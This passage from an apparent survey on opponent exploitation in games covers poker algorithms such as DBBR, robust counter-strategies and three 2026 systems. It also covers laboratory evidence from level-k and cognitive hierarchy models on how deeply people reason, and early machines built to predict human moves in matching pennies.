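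Ganzfried and Sun prove that any strategy earns the same expected payoff against a probability distribution over an opponent's strategies as against the mean of that distribution. If Ann thinks Ben is equally likely to be showing heads every time or 20% of the time, she should play the next round as if he showed heads 60% of the time.

Hidden cards make the counting harder. If Ben bets and Ann folds, she never learns whether he was bluffing, so she doesn't know whether to count it as a bet with strong cards or with weak ones. Ganzfried and Sun found an exact way to update the estimate in a class of small games with this problem. In larger games, algorithms use approximations or make assumptions about what the opponent holds.

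### Shifting an equilibrium towards the evidence

Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011), in *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, applied the whole procedure to two-player limit Texas hold 'em, in which each player gets two private cards and five shared cards are dealt in stages. The game tree has about 10¹⁸ states. Their algorithm, Deviation-Based Best Response (DBBR), starts with no data about its opponent, so its prior is that the opponent plays an approximate equilibrium.

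The authors first computed that equilibrium for a simplified game that treats similar hands as identical. DBBR then plays an equilibrium strategy for the first 1,000 hands of a match and counts the opponent's actions in each betting situation. It estimates the probability of an action as

(5p + c) / (5 + n)

where p is the action's probability in the equilibrium, n is the number of times the opponent has acted in that situation, and c is the number of times he chose that action. The 5 is the number of imaginary observations. If the equilibrium raises half the time and the opponent has raised three times out of ten, the estimate is 5.5/15, or 37%. After a thousand observations at the same rate it would be 30%, and in a situation that has never come up it stays at 50%.

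DBBR now has a rough estimate of how often the opponent raises, but not of which hands he raises with. It assumes that he chooses them sensibly. If he raises 30% of the time where the equilibrium raises 50%, DBBR starts from the equilibrium's raising hands and removes the weakest until the frequency matches. It then computes a best response to the resulting strategy, and repeats the calculation every 50 hands. It helps that best responses are quick to compute. Ganzfried and Sandholm report that approximate equilibria of the largest simplified games typically took several weeks to compute, while a best response took about an hour. With a coarser simplification, DBBR could update its model and its response in a few seconds.

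Each match lasted 3,000 hands and was replayed with the cards swapped to reduce the effect of luck. The table gives average winnings in small bets per hand, where a small bet is the lower of the game's two bet sizes. The last three opponents had entered the annual computer poker competition.

| Opponent | Equilibrium strategy | DBBR |
|---|---|---|
| Plays at random | 0.85 | 1.77 |
| Always folds | 0.65 | 0.72 |
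| Always calls | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| Always raises | 0.79 | 1.39 |
| GUS2 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Dr. Sahbak | 0.67 | 1.16 |
| Tommybot | 0.55 | 1.05 |

These averages understate the effect of exploitation, because DBBR plays the equilibrium strategy for the first third of each match. If it won at the equilibrium rate during that third, it took about 1.3 small bets per hand from Tommybot afterwards. The equilibrium strategy already beat all these opponents comfortably, so modelling them only increased the margin. Ganzfried and Sandholm chose the three competition programs because those had performed worst, and they suggest that a player might prefer to keep playing the equilibrium against stronger opponents.

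DBBR sometimes lost money because its model of the opponent was wrong. In hand 1,006 of a match against the program that always raises, DBBR reached the last betting round with nothing better than a ten. It had learned that this opponent also raised with weak cards, but it had almost no data on how the opponent responded to a raise so late in a hand, because equilibrium play seldom leads there. The model therefore used the prior, in which a player with weak cards folds. DBBR kept raising as a bluff, the opponent kept raising back, and DBBR lost a significant amount. Against both this program and GUS2, DBBR's win rate fell for several hundred hands before it began to rise.

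### How much to stake on a model

Rock-paper-scissors shows the trade-off between exploiting an opponent and being exploited. Suppose Ben has been playing rock 50% of the time and paper and scissors 25% each. Paper beats rock and loses to scissors, so it earns Ann an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points per round. If she plays paper with probability p and otherwise picks any of the three moves with equal probability, she earns an average of 0.25p. But if Ben has noticed and switched to all scissors, she loses an average of p points per round.

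Let s be the chance that he has switched. Her average result is then

(1 − s) × 0.25p − s × p = p(0.25 − 1.25s)

which is positive only if s is below 20%. The value of p doesn't affect this threshold. A smaller p makes a bad gamble cheaper, but it can't make it a good one.

Ann can also do better than mixing paper with random play. If she plays rock a third of the time and paper two thirds, she earns an average of a sixth of a point per round against Ben's old habits and can never lose more than a third of a point per round on average. A mixture of paper and random play with the same maximum loss would earn her only a twelfth. Adding rock helps because it breaks even against Ben's old habits and beats the scissors he would use to punish her paper.

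Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, introduced a general way to find such hedges. Their method adds a chance move to the start of the game. With probability q, Ben has to follow Ann's model of him. Otherwise he may play whatever hurts her most. Ann never learns which case she is in. Her equilibrium strategy for this modified game is called the restricted Nash response. In the rock-paper-scissors example, she plays at random if q is below 2/3, uses the mixture of rock and paper if q is between 2/3 and 8/9, and plays only paper if q is above 8/9.

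Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021), in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, explain that varying q gives the best available trade-offs, meaning that no other strategy earns more against the model for the same worst-case loss. In tests on two-player Texas hold 'em, Johanson and colleagues found that their strategies were substantially more robust than best responses and still profited from the suspected weakness. Ganzfried and Sun note that q is typically 0.95 or 0.99, and they think guarding against a perfect adversary is too conservative. They argue that if Ann is fairly confident in her model, she should worry more about a Ben who differs from it slightly.

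This protection removes much of the computational advantage of exploitation. Ben is partly free to react in the modified game, so a single backward pass is no longer enough. Ann has to compute an equilibrium, and for a larger game than the original.

A single q also treats every part of the model as equally reliable, although Ann may have seen Ben open the betting a thousand times and never seen him answer a late raise. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, set the probability separately for each decision, based on how much data supports the model there. Where Ann has no data, a data-biased response allows for Ben choosing whatever is worst for her. In hand 1,006, it would not have relied on a fold that DBBR had never observed. Johanson and Bowling report that the method performs well even with very little data.

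### Risking only what the opponent has given away

Restricted and data-biased responses can do worse than the value of the game. Ann might hope to avoid this by risking only her winnings. If she is 50 pennies ahead halfway through a match, she may seem able to gamble 50 on exploiting Ben and still be sure to break even.

Ganzfried and Sandholm explain the mistake in their 2011 paper. Ben may have been choosing at random, in which case Ann was just lucky. Her lucky and unlucky starts cancel out on average, but her losses from gambling after lucky starts remain. They concluded that nobody can depart from equilibrium to exploit an opponent and still guarantee the value of the game.

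*Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015) showed that this conclusion was too strong. Some games allow gifts, actions that lose money on average against an equilibrium strategy. Ann can safely risk what Ben has lost through gifts, because that part of her winnings did not come from luck. Suppose they play the version of matching pennies where Ben can hand Ann a penny, and he has carelessly done so five times. Ann can now show heads five rounds in a row. If Ben anticipates this and shows tails every time, she is back at zero, the amount equilibrium play guaranteed her.

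The impossibility result still holds in games without gifts, such as ordinary matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors. In poker, hidden cards make gifts hard to identify, so to keep her guarantee, Ann can count Ben's fold as a gift only to the extent that it would have been a mistake with every hand he could hold.

### Three systems from 2026

Three recent systems play small poker games in which researchers can compute exact results. In Kuhn poker, each player gets one card from a three-card deck, and there is a single bet. Leduc hold 'em has six cards, two betting rounds and one shared card.

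Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained a neural network that reads a record of every earlier hand against its current opponent. It learned by playing strong and weak earlier versions of itself, along with hand-written weak players such as a "maniac" that nearly always raises. The authors then tested it against the hand-written players from training and against new ones. The table shows average winnings per hand in Leduc, measured in big blinds, the standard unit for poker stakes. The last row gives the average of the maximum winnings the authors calculated for each opponent.

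| Player | 8 opponents from training | 12 new opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium strategy | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| AlphaExploitem with the record hidden | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| AlphaExploitem | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| Perfect response | 1.53 | 1.92 |

Hiding the record cuts AlphaExploitem's winnings by about half, which is good evidence that it adapts to the opponent it is playing. The paper says that the agent without its record does clearly better than equilibrium play against both familiar and new opponents, but the figures don't support this for new ones. In Kuhn poker, the skill carried over less well to new opponents. AlphaExploitem won 0.38 per hand from the players it had trained against, close to the maximum of about 0.41, but only 0.10 from new ones, about half of what was available.

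Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) trained their system, *StratFormer*, in two stages. It first learns to imitate an equilibrium strategy and predict what opponents will do. It then learns to move towards best responses, and moves further when the opponent is more exploitable. They tested it in Leduc against six styles of play, each at two strengths. They created these opponents by shifting the probabilities of an equilibrium strategy wherever it mixes between actions. Such opponents are a different kind of test from a program that always raises, because all the actions in such a mixture do equally well against an equilibrium player, just as heads and tails do in matching pennies. The equilibrium strategy therefore only about broke even, and any sizeable profit had to come from exploitation.

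Against twelve simulated opponents, StratFormer earned an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand more than the equilibrium strategy. Most of that gain came from one opponent, the stronger maniac, against which it earned 0.821 more. Its average gain against the other eleven was about 0.04. It did worse than the equilibrium strategy against four of the twelve, and worst against a player who called slightly too often, where it fell 0.171 behind. Caen and colleagues suspect that it bluffed too much against someone who rarely folds.

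The StratFormer paper describes its system as nearly safe because it lost only about 0.05 per hand to an equilibrium player. Murgoci and colleagues likewise test AlphaExploitem's soundness by playing it against an equilibrium player. But this test is weak, since even a player who always shows heads in matching pennies would pass it. Neither paper reports how much its system would lose to an opponent who responded to it perfectly.

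Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, build their method, confidence-scheduled restricted responses, around that worst-case loss. The program starts with an equilibrium strategy and groups similar situations together to get more observations of each. It treats an opponent as deviating from equilibrium only when a confidence interval, adjusted for repeated checking, excludes the equilibrium frequency by a clear margin. It then uses the smallest deviation the interval allows. It computes restricted responses for several values of q and calculates exactly how much each would lose to a perfect adversary. It plays a response only if that loss is within a budget, which was 0.15 chips per hand in Leduc.

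In the final fifth of 800-hand matches against each of 24 programmed opponents, the method earned 0.209 chips per hand more than equilibrium play. A perfect response would have earned 1.169. A simpler method used the same model but played a full best response half the time and the equilibrium otherwise. It earned slightly more, 0.227, but could have lost up to 2.04 chips per hand. A full best response is no less risky when there is less to gain. In one comparison, the best response to the opponent that offered the least to gain was the most exploitable strategy.

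Li and Huang also tested opponents designed to punish exploitation. One played badly until the program began to exploit it, then switched to a perfect response. The program lost 0.009 chips per hand against this opponent, compared with 1.25 without the budget. The budget is more permissive than safe exploitation as defined in 2015, because it allows an expected loss in every hand, whether or not the opponent has given up any value by making mistakes.

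This caution makes the program slow to learn. Li and Huang estimate that it needs about a thousand observations to confirm that an opponent does something 28% of the time instead of 10%. Twelve of the opponents deviated slightly in many situations instead of making one obvious blunder. Using a version of the test suited to longer matches, the program acted against only one of them within 800 hands, five within 2,400 and seven within 5,000. Rare blunders were no easier to find. In a larger version of Leduc, three opponents made errors that would have earned a perfect response at least 1.3 chips per hand, but those situations arose so rarely that the program won nothing extra from them in 800 hands.

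### How far exploitation has replaced equilibrium

Most of these algorithms still compute an equilibrium. DBBR uses one as its prior and its opening strategy. StratFormer starts by imitating one and stays partly tied to it during training. Li and Huang's program starts from one, measures deviations from it, and returns to it when the evidence is too weak. Among the 2026 systems, only AlphaExploitem learns without an equilibrium, and one was computed only for its tests.

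This weakens the claim that exploitation lets an AI avoid solving the game. Ganzfried and Sandholm say that DBBR extends naturally to more players and to games that are not zero-sum. The calculation extends, but an equilibrium is a safe default only in two-player zero-sum games. AlphaExploitem gives the claim more support because it learned to exploit opponents without an equilibrium to copy, although only in games small enough to solve.

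Li and Huang's safety check also can't be used in full no-limit hold 'em, because it requires an exact best response over the whole game tree, which is too large to compute. Milec, Kubíček and Lisý handle larger games by searching a few moves ahead and estimating the rest with a function, usually a neural network, that predicts the results of equilibrium play. In no-limit hold 'em, their method exploited Slumbot, a strong poker program, significantly more than an earlier way of approximating a best response. But it needs a model of the opponent, and it estimates later play as if the opponent made no mistakes beyond the moves searched.

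### Programmed opponents and people

A program that always raises will keep raising even after losing for 3,000 hands. All of AlphaExploitem's Leduc test opponents follow fixed tables of probabilities. One of its new Kuhn opponents changes style every 50 hands, regardless of how the match is going. StratFormer was tested on opponents it hadn't seen in training, but they were generated in the same way as its training opponents. Li and Huang's adaptive opponents are the hardest of these tests, and the results show that the program can limit its losses, but not that it could keep making money from someone who gradually improves.

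The size of the errors matters as much as whether they last. Researchers often choose or design test opponents with weaknesses worth finding. Li and Huang also tried opponents that nobody had designed to be weak, using twelve copies of a program whose training in the bluffing game Liar's Dice they had stopped early. A perfect response would have won between 0.03 and 0.48 per hand against these copies, but the method gained only 0.0065 on average. These results suggest that if human errors are small and spread over many decisions, an algorithm starting from scratch would need thousands of hands to exploit them, and a person may change style or leave the table before then.

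An algorithm could start with a better prior than an equilibrium, which contains no information about how people play. Ganzfried and Sun note that historical data would be preferable where it exists. How much it would help depends on which mistakes people share, and tests on programmed opponents cannot show which ones they do.

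## Laboratory measurements of how deeply people reason

If people make the same mistakes, a program could start with a model of those mistakes and profit from the first hand onward, instead of playing a thousand hands to learn one opponent's habits. Experimental economists have been measuring such mistakes since the early 1990s. They mostly use games that volunteers play once, against strangers, so that nobody can learn from earlier rounds and the choices reflect how people reason about an opponent they know nothing about.

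### Guessing two thirds of the average

In the best-known of these games, each player writes down a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins a fixed prize. The average can't exceed 100, so guessing above 66.7 makes no sense. If nobody guesses above 66.7, guessing above 44.4 makes no sense either. Repeating the argument eventually rules out every number except 0, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0.

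In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had groups of 15 to 18 people play four rounds of a guessing game, with a prize of 20 Deutschmarks (about $13) per round. The target was two thirds of the average guess in four sessions, half the average in three, and four thirds in three. First-round guesses averaged 37 in the two-thirds game and 27 in the half game. Nobody in either game chose 0, and only 6% chose a number below 10.

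Nagel supposed that people start from 50, the average if everyone guesses at random, and multiply it by the target fraction once or a few times. In the two-thirds game, this gives 33.3 after one step, 22.2 after two and 14.8 after three. Almost half of the guesses in the two-thirds and half games were close to the one-step or two-step number, and few fell between those numbers. Only 6% to 10% were at three steps or beyond. In the half game, the best guess given what people actually did was about 13.5, close to the 12.5 that two steps give, so someone who reasoned further would have done worse.

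### Levels, hierarchies and noise

The level-k model extends Nagel's idea to other games. A level-0 player ignores the other players and, in most versions of the model, chooses each action with equal probability. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. Every player above level 0 is therefore playing exploitatively, using a crude model in which all opponents reason exactly one step less than she does.

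Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, made the opponent model less crude. In their version, a level-k player thinks the others are a mixture of all the lower levels. The share of players at level k follows a Poisson distribution,

f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

where τ is the average number of reasoning steps. A level-k player believes that the share of level-h players among the others is

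f(h) / (f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1))

for each h below k. She gets the relative shares of the lower levels right, but overlooks everyone who reasons as far as she does or further. Camerer and his co-authors justify this by people's overconfidence about their relative skill. They chose the Poisson distribution because each further step puts more strain on working memory, so fewer and fewer people should take it.

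They suggest τ = 1.5 as a general-purpose guess. In the two-thirds game it gives the following predictions.

| Level | Share of players | Average the player expects | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | none | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 50 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 40 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 35.9 | 23.9 |
| 4 or more | 7% | about 34 | between 22 and 23 |

The average of all these guesses is about 33.5, so the best guess is about 22. The equilibrium of this game is easy to compute, and Ann can find it in a minute with a pencil, but she loses if she plays it. This is because the other players are not playing their part of the equilibrium, and in a game with many players an equilibrium strategy guarantees her nothing.

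With only two players, guessing 0 never loses. If Ann guesses 10 and Ben guesses 40, their average is 25 and the target is 16.7, which is closer to 10. The lower number always wins. When Camerer and colleagues ran the two-player game, 24 students at Pasadena City College guessed 54 on average and 24 students at Caltech guessed 22. An opponent who chose 0 every time would have won or tied against all of them without any model of how students think. The cognitive hierarchy model predicted these guesses poorly, because it predicts that everyone above level 0 will choose 0, and far fewer people did.

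Quantal response, the exponential model of noisy choice described earlier, relaxes the assumption that players always choose their best option. They make fewer mistakes the higher their precision λ. In a quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, everyone chooses in this noisy way and correctly anticipates how noisy the others are. The cognitive hierarchy model instead assumes that players above level 0 respond perfectly to inaccurate beliefs about other players.

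### Who is guessing

Camerer and colleagues collected results from two dozen groups that played guessing games. The table shows some of the groups for which the equilibrium was 0. The last column gives the value of τ that best reproduces each group's average.

| Group | Number of people | Average guess | Two thirds of the average | Estimated τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of a Caltech board | 73 | 42.6 | 28.4 | 0.5 |
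| Chief executives | 20 | 37.9 | 25.3 | 1.0 |
| Eighty-year-olds | 33 | 37.0 | 24.7 | 1.1 |
| US high-school students | 52 | 32.5 | 21.7 | 1.6 |
| Portfolio managers | 26 | 24.3 | 16.2 | 2.8 |
| Newspaper readers | 7,884 | 23.0 | 15.3 | 3.0 |
| Game theorists | 136 | 19.1 | 12.7 | 3.7 |

The newspaper readers entered three contests in the 1990s. They chose to take part and had time to think, which probably explains why they guessed lower than most classroom groups. Their most common guess was 1, and the game theorists' was 0. Many in both groups therefore played the equilibrium or something close to it, and lost. But when the Danish newspaper *Politiken* ran a contest in 2005 with a prize of 5,000 kroner, 19,196 people entered and the average guess was about 33, with clusters at 33.3 and 22.2.

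A player who knew only that τ is usually about 1.5 would have guessed 22. In every group in the table, that guess would have been closer to the target than the equilibrium guess of 0. It would have been almost exactly right for the Danish readers and the high-school students. But in the earlier newspaper contests it would have missed by about 7 and lost, because so many people entered that thousands guessed closer.

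### Levels in other games

Someone who guesses 33 may have taken one step of reasoning, or may just like the number. To tell the difference, researchers observe the same person in several games where each level of reasoning leads to a different choice.

Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson measured how deeply people reason in 1994 and 1995, using small games in which each player had three actions. They collected 400 choices in ten games and then 576 in twelve more, and gave people points that raised their chance of winning a cash prize. They concluded from the 1994 games that people mostly reasoned one or two steps or played the equilibrium. They estimated the share of level-0 players, who choose at random, at zero in the first study and 17% in the second, with a margin of error from 6% to 30%. Camerer and colleagues found that three of the later games don't fit a hierarchy of reasoning steps, because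 many people chose the equilibrium action even though no number of steps from random play leads to it.

Miguel Costa-Gomes and Vincent Crawford designed a more precise test for *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games* (2006). Each player has her own range of allowed guesses and earns more the closer her guess is to a given multiple of the other player's guess. Suppose Ann may guess from 100 to 500 and aims for 0.7 times Ben's number, while Ben may guess from 300 to 900 and aims for 1.3 times hers. At level 1, Ann expects Ben to guess 600 on average, so she guesses 420. At level 2, she expects Ben to guess 390, which is 1.3 times the middle of her own range, so she guesses 273. Her equilibrium guess is 210.

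Participants played sixteen such games without learning the results. Of the 88 people in the main treatment, 43 made exactly the guess in at least seven games that one particular type of player would make. Twenty of them matched level 1, twelve matched level 2, three matched level 3 and eight matched the equilibrium. With hundreds of possible guesses in each game, so many exact matches can hardly be luck. This is the best evidence that some people reason in these steps. The other 45 participants did not follow any single rule so closely.

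In the 11–20 game of Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein (2012), two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 20. The natural starting point is 20, and each step of reasoning lowers the request by one. The table compares the equilibrium with the choices of 108 students, and its last column gives the average amount each request would have earned against them.

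| Request | Equilibrium share | Students' share | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 6% | 20.0 |
| 19 | 10% | 12% | 20.2 |
| 18 | 15% | 30% | 20.4 |
| 17 | 20% | 32% | 23.0 |
| 16 | 25% | 6% | 22.4 |
| 15 | 25% | 1% | 16.2 |
| 11 to 14 | 0% | 13% | at most 14.2 |

Nearly three quarters of the students took one to three steps of reasoning. An equilibrium player would have earned 20.3 shekels on average against them, about what the students earned against each other. A player who knew how the students choose would have asked for 17 and earned 23, or 13% more. She would have needed to know the most common depth of reasoning quite precisely, because asking for 15 would have earned less than asking for 20, which requires no reasoning.

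### Predicting choices in new games

Researchers can usually tune a model until it fits choices they have already seen. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, tested the leading models on games not used to tune them. They pooled ten published data sets, with almost 14,000 choices in 142 two-player games. They repeatedly tuned each model on nine tenths of the games and scored it on the rest by the probability it had assigned to the choices people made.

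In 82% of the games, some people chose actions that no Nash equilibrium uses, which would have given the equilibrium model a likelihood of zero. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore mixed its predictions with random choice. The best mixture was well over half random, and it still predicted worse than every behavioural model in all but two of the data sets.

Among the behavioural models, those based only on levels and those based only on noise did about equally well overall. Stahl and Wilson's 1994 model, which combines the two, was the most accurate of the existing ones. Wright and Leyton-Brown then found a simpler combination that predicted better. It is a cognitive hierarchy in which everyone above level 0 responds noisily, with τ = 1.12 and λ = 0.20 when payoffs are in cents. With that precision, a person who thinks one action is worth a cent more than another chooses it 55% of the time,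 rising to 88% if the difference is ten cents.

According to this model, about a third of people are at level 0 and do not think about their opponent at all. Many researchers assume that this share is close to zero. The estimate could be high because the model attributes to random choice whatever it cannot explain. But Wright and Leyton-Brown take it seriously because they also found a large share in models that account for errors separately.

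The two-parameter model made a typical test set of roughly 1,400 choices about 10¹¹⁰ times as likely as random guessing did, which is a factor of only about 1.2 per choice. In a game with three actions, this is comparable to assigning a probability of 40% instead of 33% to the action a person takes. Some of the remaining uncertainty is unavoidable, since different people choose differently in the same game. Such a model is more useful for predicting how a crowd will divide than what one person will do.

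Wright and Leyton-Brown also disagree with the usual advice to set τ to 1.5. Using the original cognitive hierarchy model, without noise, they estimate τ from their pooled data at between 0.70 and 0.76, about half that value. This would raise the best guess in the guessing game from 22 to 27. In the four games with more than five actions per player, their estimate was only 0.22. If that held for larger games in general, people would be furthest from equilibrium in the games where computing one is hardest, but four games are too few to establish this.

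Part of the problem may be the assumption that levels follow a Poisson distribution. Xu, Cheng and Chen (2023), in *Improving Quantal Cognitive Hierarchy Model Through Iterative Population Learning*, estimated each player's mixture of levels directly from her choices. They used data from a 49-round laboratory game won by whoever picks the lowest number that no one else has chosen. Their model came nearly 50% closer to the observed choices than the standard version, though this measures fit, not prediction in new games.

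In the largest study so far, *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2025), Jian-Qiao Zhu, Joshua Peterson, Benjamin Enke and Thomas Griffiths collected more than 90,000 choices in over 2,400 computer-generated two-player games. They trained a neural network on these choices without any assumption about levels of reasoning. It predicted people's choices better than the leading theories did, so people's behaviour contains regularities that the theories miss. They then modified the network to make it easier to interpret, and found that how well people respond to their beliefs and how well they reason about the other player both depend heavily on how complicated the game is. An AI developer with enough data could therefore build a better opponent model than any formula in this section, at least for games similar to those in the data.

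### What a prediction is worth

Accurate predictions help an exploiter only if they lead to better choices. Camerer and colleagues calculated what a player would have earned by best responding to the cognitive hierarchy model's forecast, and compared this with the earnings from best responding to the equilibrium forecast. For each set of games, they estimated τ only from the other sets. The table gives total earnings in experimental points. The last column shows the most a player could have earned by knowing exactly how often people chose each action.

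| Games | Average participant | Response to equilibrium | Response to cognitive hierarchy | Perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set of small matrix games | 195 | 200 | 208 | 243 |
| Second set | 586 | 616 | 641 | 664 |
| Third set | 264 | 279 | 286 | 306 |
| Games whose equilibrium requires randomizing | 328 | 311 | 460 | 708 |
| Market-entry games | 118 | 120 | 128 | 176 |

In four of the five sets, the model would have earned its user 7% to 9% more than the average participant. In the fifth, made up of games that require randomizing, the gain was 40%, while following the equilibrium forecast would have earned less than the average participant made. The first section's argument for modelling an opponent was strongest for these games, because equilibrium play in them profits little from an opponent's mistakes. The model captured between 17% and 71% of the profit available with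 perfect knowledge, and less than half of it in three of the five sets.

One of the randomizing games has these payoffs for Ann, who chooses the row. Ben loses what she gains.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Middle | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Bottom | −1 | −1 | 0 |

In equilibrium, Ben plays Right two thirds of the time and Ann loses a third of a point per round. People in Ben's position chose Right 83% of the time, and the model predicted 84%. Ann's best response to them is always to play Bottom, which halves her loss to 0.17 points per round. People in Ann's position chose Bottom least often of her three options, perhaps because it can never win.

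A betting game that Ylva Sovik studied in 2000 produced a much less useful forecast. A computer picks one of four equally likely states, A, B, C or D. Ann learns either that the state is A or B, or that it is C or D. Ben learns the exact state if it is A or D, and otherwise learns only that it is B or C. Each then decides whether to bet, and points change hands only if both do. Ann wins 32 points from Ben in A and 20 in C, and loses 28 to him in B and 16 in D.

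Suppose Ann hears that the state is A or B. In A, Ben knows he would lose and refuses to bet, so Ann can only get a bet in B, where she loses. Yet 77% of people in her position bet. In equilibrium, the two players never both bet. As Camerer and colleagues say, their model comes closer to what people did.

But Ben should bet when he hears "B or C". People in Ann's position bet 77% of the time when the state was B and 53% of the time when it was C, so betting earns him an average of 0.5 × 0.77 × 28 − 0.5 × 0.53 × 20, or about 5.5 points. The model, with τ = 1.5, predicted 46% for B and 89% for C. Using those figures, he would have expected to lose about 2.5 points and stayed out, as the equilibrium recommends, missing the profit. The model correctly predicted that people would bet too much, but it was wrong about which state they would bet in more often.

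All these calculations hold the participants' choices fixed. Nobody actually played the recommended strategies, and nobody had an opportunity to notice them and respond.

### Limited ability or a low opinion of others

A low level may reflect either a limit on how far someone can think or their beliefs about the other players. Ben may guess 33 because he cannot reason any further, or because he expects everyone else to guess blindly. A game theorist who guesses 15 presumably knows that the equilibrium is 0. The difference matters to an exploiter because Ben can change his opinion of his opponents much more quickly than his ability.

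Marina Agranov, Elizabeth Potamites, Andrew Schotter and Chloe Tergiman (2012) told some undergraduates in the two-thirds game that they were playing against graduate students in economics, and others that they were playing against computers that chose at random. The undergraduates guessed lower against the graduate students. Their measured level of reasoning therefore depended on whom they thought they were facing, as it should if they were choosing sensibly.

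Incentives have a similar effect. In the theory of Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta (2016), a person takes another step of reasoning only if she expects the benefit to exceed the mental effort. They tested it with a variant of the 11–20 game. Students requested less when the bonus for undercutting the other player was larger, and also when they believed their opponent was more sophisticated. Camerer and colleagues report that τ roughly doubled in a guessing game when the stakes rose from $1 to $4 per person per round, but only 14 people played for the higher stakes, so this result is weak on its own.

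How deeply people reason still depends partly on their ability. In the dirty faces game, each of two players sees the other's face but not their own, and both hear that at least one face is dirty. A player who sees a clean face can conclude that her own is dirty. A player who sees a dirty face has to wait to see whether the other player immediately claims to be dirty. If he doesn't, he must have seen a dirty face too, so hers is dirty. *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information* (Lin, 2022) reviews experiments on this game. In two of them, about half of the participants could not manage two steps of reasoning. In a later experiment, people continued to fail when their opponents were robots programmed to reason perfectly, so a low opinion of other people cannot explain those failures. Other studies found that the failures are related to cognitive ability.

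Both explanations can be true of the same person. In *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2009) ran games designed to separate the two. They found that people choose noisily, some more than others, and that in some games people systematically underestimate how well others respond to payoffs.

If Ben knew that his opponent was a powerful AI, he would probably think harder and expect more of it than of fellow students. The laboratory estimates would then understate how deeply he reasons. But the dirty faces results suggest that many people would not reason much more deeply.

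### Whether a level belongs to a person

An exploiter who has watched Ben play one game may not be able to predict how deeply he will reason in another. In *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015) had the same people play two families of games, one based on undercutting an opponent and one on two-person guessing. People's estimated levels in the two families were uncorrelated, and knowing which of two people reasoned more deeply in one family did not help predict which would in the other. Levels were fairly consistent within one family but not the other, and direct tests of strategic reasoning generally did not predict them.

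Several other experiments, including Stahl and Wilson's, found more stability, but they mostly compared similar games. It seems safest to treat a level as describing how a person approaches a particular kind of game. Averages over many people are more dependable than individual levels. Camerer and colleagues lost only a little accuracy when they predicted one set of games with a τ estimated from the others. A general model of people is therefore a reasonable starting point for an exploiter who has never met Ben, and a record of his play in a different game may add little. Researchers have also estimated levels for firms and language models.

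### What happens after the first round

In the later rounds of Nagel's experiment, guesses moved towards the equilibrium, but she found that people did not reason more deeply as they gained experience. They started from the previous round's average instead of 50, and the most common depth was still two steps. If everyone did exactly this in the two-thirds game, each round's average would be 4/9 of the last. An initial average of 37 would fall to 16, 7 and 3, so people can approach an equilibrium without working it out.

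First-round behaviour still matters in contests that happen only once or have no clear precedent. The survey *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* gives the US government's auction of radio spectrum as an example. It also notes that in games with several equilibria, the first choices can have a lasting effect on which one people settle on.

In a repeated game, a model of first-round play soon leads to worse guesses than equilibrium play. A guess of 22 beats a guess of 0 only while the average is above 16.5, and on the idealized path from 37 to 3, the average falls below 16.5 in the second round. From then on, the equilibrium player, who lost at the start, beats an exploiter who has not updated her model.

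## Programs that predict people in repeated guessing games

A model of first-round play soon goes out of date, but a program that plays the same person hundreds of times can correct its model after every round. In a 1953 Bell Laboratories memorandum, Claude Shannon described a "mind-reading machine" that did this in matching pennies. D. W. Hagelbarger had already designed a more elaborate one, which he described in a 1956 paper. Both men thought that people cannot keep choosing at random and let the last few results influence their next choice. Their machines looked for these patterns and predicted that a player would repeat them in the same situation. If a player had switched between heads and tails after each of the last three losses, for example, the machine would predict another switch after the next loss.

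Hagelbarger's machine won 5,218 of 9,795 plays (53.3%), according to Tian, Li and colleagues (2019) in *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory*. It won 641 more plays than it lost. A machine that tossed a coin would usually have finished with wins and losses within about 200 of each other, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

In a short match, however, luck would hide an edge of this size. The machine gained about 0.065 pennies per round, so its expected lead after n rounds is 0.065n. The standard error of the lead, which measures the typical effect of luck, is √n. The expected lead reaches two standard errors when 0.065n = 2√n, which takes a little over 900 rounds. After a hundred rounds, a machine with this edge would be behind more than a fifth of the time.

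### The habits of people who are trying to be unpredictable

Dyson, Wilbiks and colleagues (2016), in *Negative outcomes evoke cyclic irrational decisions in Rock, Paper, Scissors*, looked for patterns that a prediction program could use. They had 31 people play 225 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a computer that chose at random. The participants played rock 35.6% of the time and the other two moves about 32% each. An opponent who always played paper would have gained 3.4 points per hundred rounds and needed about 2,300 rounds to build a lead of two standard errors. The preference for rock is of little use to an exploiter, and in this experiment it was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

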